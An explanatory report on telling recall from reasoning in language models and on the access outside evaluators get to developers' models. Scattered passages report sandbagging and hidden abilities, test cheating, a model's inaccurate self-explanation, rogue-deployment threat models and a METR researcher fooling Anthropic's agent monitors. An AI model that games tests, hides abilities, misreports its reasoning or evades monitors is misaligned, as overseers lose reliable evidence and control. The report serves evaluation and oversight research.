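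The vector g measures how much the model's loss on a given text would change if each weight changed slightly. H describes how the loss on all the training data curves as the weights change, which accounts for some weights being easier to shift than others. The score is high if training on the document pushes the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. H is too big to calculate for a large model, so researchers approximate it.

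In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare factual recall with simple mathematics. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and scored 5 million training documents totalling about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

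For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to do the calculation. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for finding a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while most factual questions depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures for these problems.

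The contrast is less striking than it looks from the percentages, because there were few mathematical answers to find. A keyword search of part of the sample found a complete answer to only 1 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For 13 of the questions, it found individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents that weren't among the 500 most influential. Those 13 cases are better evidence than the percentages that the model wasn't copying.

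Influence scores may also pick out the wrong documents. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small GPT-2-type models. The researchers trained each model with and without the sentences containing a particular point of grammar or fact, and checked whether the scores picked out those sentences. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the grammar or fact in question. The paper also cites work in which ordinary keyword search beat an influence method at finding documents that state a fact.

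Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, hadn't explicitly checked whether influential documents had the relevant content. Ruis and colleagues had instead tested their influence scores on a model's fine-tuning data, and found that removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did. The scores therefore seem to find documents that matter, but they don't show what the model learned from them. Retraining checks also take a lot of computing time, even in small experiments. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that its retraining checks took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single chip.

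### Matching an answer to the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler tool, which searches for exact matches between a model's answer and its training data. The tool covers everything the Allen Institute for AI used to train three of its open OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens. It sorts the text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words, so a search takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool finds the longest passages that the answer shares with the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten source documents for each.

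That is over 1,800 times as much text as Ruis and colleagues could score. If Cohere's models trained on a similar amount, a question that had leaked into the training data 100 times had about a 5% chance of appearing in the sample at all. Ruis and colleagues accept that their models might have relied on rare documents missing from the sample, but they think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics.

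Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove that a document caused the output. In one of their examples, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition, and the tool found one step word for word in the fine-tuning data. The step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. This is standard, so the match is little evidence that the model had seen the competition problem. The model may have learned the step from that document, from many others, or from general practice with the formula.

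The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code breaks up the matching passages, so the original no longer ranks first when the passage is long. Finding few matches is therefore only weak evidence of originality. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B and found little copied text, of which 86% was in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. The model could still have learned those judgements from documents that worded them differently.

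### How models add

A model could do arithmetic by looking up memorised sums, by following the method taught in schools, or in some other way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four open models, including Llama 3 8B, do it. They ran a model on one sum, replaced part of its internal activity with activity recorded during another, and measured how the answer changed. The parts that affected the answer most included a small share of the model's neurons, the simple units that do much of its calculation. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or processing stage, were enough to do the arithmetic.

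Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%.

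Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a proper algorithm. The rules are memorised, but the model can't be storing each sum in its own neuron, because about half a million pairs of whole numbers have a total between 0 and 1,000 and the researchers identified only 3,200 important neurons for addition. Llama 3 8B treats each number in this range as a single symbol, so a model that splits numbers into digits might work differently. The researchers also chose the categories of rule themselves and may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise.

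Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

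When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This account was wrong, even though Claude had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it.

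Claude also used the memorised one-digit sum in places that don't look like sums. The same internal feature was active when it predicted the publication year of a paper in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it worked out, as a person might, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

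Claude used both recall and reasoning to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It relied partly on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, but it also identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas. When researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

A model may be able to add even if its method is unfamiliar, but the method matters for predicting its results on sums that nobody has tested. For example, if the model uses rules tied to particular ranges of numbers, a tester has a reason to try larger numbers and see whether the model fails.

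These methods explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of their successes. Anthropic says understanding even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human effort. Current models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so nobody can yet check a whole solution this way.

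### Separating recall from reasoning

If a model used some weights only for recall, researchers could remove them and see what it can still do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They expected that changing weights used for general skills would raise the model's loss on many texts, while changing weights used to recite one passage would hardly affect the average loss. They therefore looked for combinations of weights that had little effect on the average loss and removed many of them from three of the model's 32 layers. This cut the share of a set of memorised passages that the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%.

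| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

These results suggest that recall and reasoning are the ends of a range, with mathematics closer to recitation than factual questions are. With the weights removed, the model seems to have lost arithmetic in particular. In a problem about sheep, it wrote the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This fits the finding that models add with memorised rules, but Merullo and colleagues accept that the removed weights might instead have contained mechanisms for precise calculation that few texts require.

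Other attempts to separate recall from reasoning have also succeeded only partly. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that disabling the parts of a model linked to recall lowered factual accuracy by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random parts of the same size made a difference of 2%, so the effects were specific, but most of each ability survived. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained on abstract procedures before ordinary text learned better from later training on language, code and mathematics, which suggests that models can learn some useful procedures before they learn facts.

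*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that a single direction in a model's internal activity can distinguish reasoning questions from recall questions, and examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. Because it may change, an auditor who wanted to reuse a detector based on it would have to know whether the developer had trained the model again and, if so, recheck the detector.

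### When internal evidence disagrees with a score

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the clearest case of internal evidence conflicting with a test score. Its score on MATH-500 rose even when its training rewarded random or wrong answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the model's internals to see whether memorization explained the gain. As it trained on wrong rewards, the model got better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo models got worse at both.

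The researchers then copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time. The results suggested that the model began to retrieve memorised answers in layers 18 to 20. The researchers could raise or lower its performance on leaked questions by turning certain neurons up or down. They used another mathematics test, LiveMathBench, as a control because they considered it free of leaks. The model's scores on it rose only slightly, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were right, wrong or random. This looks more like learning to present a solution than remembering the answers.

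On MATH-500, by contrast, much of the gain probably came from recall. But Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show. Some of those answers may have improved through better presentation or chance. Suspicion of a leak had also first come from the model's outputs, when it completed test questions from memory.

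Internal evidence can also reveal an ability before a test does. In experiments on "grokking", small networks learn arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. They soon memorise the training examples but score near chance on new ones for a long time, then suddenly improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research which found that a general method had been forming gradually while the test score stayed flat. The researchers knew what to look for because they had already analysed the finished network. Nearly all such evidence comes from looking back after training, according to Barez and colleagues, so testers can't yet rely on it to predict what a new model is about to learn.

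## What outside evaluators are told and what difference it makes

Evaluators need a model's training data to trace an answer to its sources, and its weights to study how it computes. For most commercial models, only the developer has either, so outside evaluators depend on what the developer agrees to show them. Since 2025, several developers have shown a few evaluators much more than a model's outputs.

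### The case for more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what an auditor can do with each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's inputs | Test sets and searches for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Searches guided by that information |
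| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to fine-tune | Stronger attacks, recovery of hidden skills, study of internal mechanisms |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, methods, deployment details and internal test results | Checks on how the developer built the model, and better-aimed tests |

Outside-the-box access is access to the development record.

One argument against relying on black-box access is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't prove that there are none. An auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter placed around it. And if the developer knows the test questions, it can correct the model's behaviour on those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

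With white-box access, software can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. These researchers found the weaknesses without seeing inside GPT-4 or Claude 2, but they needed white-box access to some model, and an auditor with the real weights could have searched directly. Fine-tuning also requires more than a chat window, and in the experiments with password-locked models it was usually the best way to recover a hidden ability.

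Another of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can compare the model's replies to conservative and liberal users. An auditor with white-box access can also check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes the two groups. If it doesn't, the model can't be tailoring its answers to their politics. But this test will rarely rule out such tailoring, because any model that follows a conversation well will probably register a user's stated politics, whether or not it panders to them.

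The development record mostly helps auditors decide where to look. Finding good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, and having the developer's own code would save that time. Internal test results let auditors focus on what the developer didn't test. In the auditing game, such information would have cleared up the blue team's suspicion of Yew.

Casper and colleagues survey techniques but don't compare audits done with and without each kind of access. They make a strong case that access lets auditors do more, but a weaker case that it leads them to the right conclusion. They accept that access is necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

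### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the weights themselves, which a competitor or criminal could then use. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** Auditors can run their software on the model remotely without being able to copy the weights. This is hard to design, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct them. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and hand them over to run on the real one.
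- **Physical:** Auditors can work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit nuclear sites.
- **Legal:** Contracts can impose confidentiality, and the law can prohibit conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues think a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

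They say little about cost, beyond noting that other industries pay for on-site inspection. The cost is considerable. Six evaluators working for four months, as in one arrangement described below, add up to two years of one person's work, and the developer's staff also have to find documents and answer questions. That much work may be reasonable for a handful of leading models, but nobody could do it for every model a hospital or school might buy.

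### METR's checklist for GPT-5

In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It estimated that the model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by speeding up AI research, surviving on its own outside its developer's control, or sabotaging its developer.

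This conclusion would have been unreliable if GPT-5 had been hiding its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR determine that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. But written reasoning can also be misleading, so METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of statements about the model and its development. METR says the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and the monitoring results weren't misleading.

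The public doesn't know exactly what OpenAI told METR. Lucas Sato of METR said in a LessWrong comment that the redactions covered further details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. The wording still matters to readers, because "we did not train on these tasks" is a stronger statement than "we are not aware of having trained on them".

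The table shows what conclusions different statements by a developer can support. The first two rows follow from the experiments on leaked tests and hidden abilities, and the last three draw on information that METR used in later assessments.

| Statement | What it supports, if true | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test wasn't in the training data | The model didn't simply recall its right answers | The developer's search may have missed paraphrases |
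| Training didn't reward poor performance | A low score reflects a real limit | The model may be underperforming by its own strategy |
| The developer's own benchmarks gave similar results | The outside test wasn't unusually hard or easy for this model | Both sets of tests may share a weakness |
| Training didn't shape the written reasoning to look good | Reasoning with no sign of cheating is better evidence of honesty | The model may leave things out anyway |
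| The model can't reason at length without writing it down | A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch a complex plan | A simple plan may not need written reasoning |

Evaluators can independently check some of what the developer tells them, for example by testing how well the model does with its reasoning switched off. They have to trust the developer for most of it, and even an honest developer can be mistaken, as the consortium behind Soofi S was about its training data.

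In the earlier example, an 80% chance of recall left a tester's belief at 0.54 after a correct answer. Suppose that 80% is the chance that the test leaked, that the model recalls any leaked answer, and that the developer now says there was no leak. If developers say this whenever it is true, but also in 20% of the cases where a leak occurred, the chance of a leak falls to 44% and a correct answer raises the tester's belief to 0.65. If they are wrong in only 5% of those cases, a correct answer raises the belief to 0.79. A developer's statement is therefore much more informative if someone has measured how often its searches miss leaks, as NVIDIA did.

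METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 relied more on what the developer supplied, because cheating had made METR's own measurement unreliable. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk based on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

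### Four companies and one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered companies instead of a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

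It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it robust against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits the broad analysis and deep access for letting it state this limit without the caveats that earlier projects needed.

Two pieces of non-public information supported the limit. Details of the models' architecture showed that none of them could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. The companies also stated that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR combined this information with its own experiments, including tests on four benchmarks with reasoning switched off. Ordinary prompts could have shown that the models did badly without written reasoning, but not that their architecture ruled out long chains of unwritten reasoning.

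Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks and try to get past the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. An outside tester who could only query the models could not have examined the monitoring.

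METR acknowledges the report's weaknesses. No company could veto the report, but each could redact or anonymise its own information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether the four participants were the only ones that started. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says its need for good working relationships with the companies affected some of its judgement calls.

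### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions of sensitive information.

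These terms improve on earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic block the review altogether, though the company asked for no redactions.

The new arrangement soon led METR to disagree with Anthropic. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. After reading a private version of the report and other internal data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

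*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was also less reassuring than the public one. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in private it gave a best estimate just below 2 and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but only someone who had seen the private report could know how close the estimate was to 2.

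METR also made its own assessment and found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check these conclusions. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem because another expert might have read it differently.

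A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and said the company was still assessing this trade-off. The public could therefore rely on better-informed experts, but had little more evidence to examine for itself.

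### The OpenAI pilots

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations with narrower assignments. The table combines the terms that two of these organisations published with the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

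| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of transcripts, monitoring records and intermediate versions from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
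| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information and to delay publication, but it can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the arrangement. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

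Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. OpenAI also decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the public will learn nothing from this pilot about models that OpenAI hasn't released.

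Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to staff. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

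A dispute followed within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Meinke is right, a clean report would provide little evidence about the rest of that model's training or about other models. Outsiders know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to discuss its conditions.

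### What published reports disclose

Most readers will never have an evaluator's access, so they have to rely on what companies publish. METR staff contributed to STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. It currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons (METR, 2025). Under STREAM, a company should identify the model version it tested, say which safeguards were active, and describe its elicitation, including prompts and tools, in enough detail for readers to judge whether the model had a fair chance. The company should also report how it built and scored each test and how people did on it. Readers need most of these facts to interpret a failure, but the facts don't reveal whether a model succeeded by recalling memorized answers.

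That depends on the training data, and companies disclose very little about it. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score developers' transparency out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, though the researchers also changed some of the questions and added new companies. Training data was one of the subjects companies were most secretive about.

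The safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to put serious effort into elicitation, to guard against models that underperform on purpose, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators with adequate access. They report the details to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, which advises testers to define what they want to measure, report their settings and statistical uncertainty, and claim no more than the results support. Testers can follow most of that advice without the developer's help.

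### When a private test tells a buyer more

Companies have also argued that outputs are the better evidence. While lobbying over the EU's AI law in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful argument. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because querying a system gives concrete evidence of what it does, while a description of how it was built may be incomplete or out of date. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and carry less risk of leaks.

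Another weakness of disclosure is that the developer usually chooses what to disclose. It can release reassuring facts and withhold a worrying one, and readers have no way of noticing. Even at Anthropic, where METR could investigate for itself, the company decided how much of the evidence the public saw.

A hospital that wants a system to read X-rays could test it on 400 recent cases that no developer has seen, with diagnoses confirmed by the hospital's own doctors. If the system gets 90% of them right, the hospital knows that the system's accuracy on such patients is about 87% to 93%. No statement about training data would give it that figure. The hospital would need the developer's help only for what its sample can't cover, such as whether an update has changed the model, or whether the model fails on a rare condition missing from both the 400 cases and the training data.

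METR wanted to know whether agents could hide a plan from a company's monitors and how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It couldn't answer either question by privately testing a released model, because the answers depended on internal systems and on models the public couldn't use.
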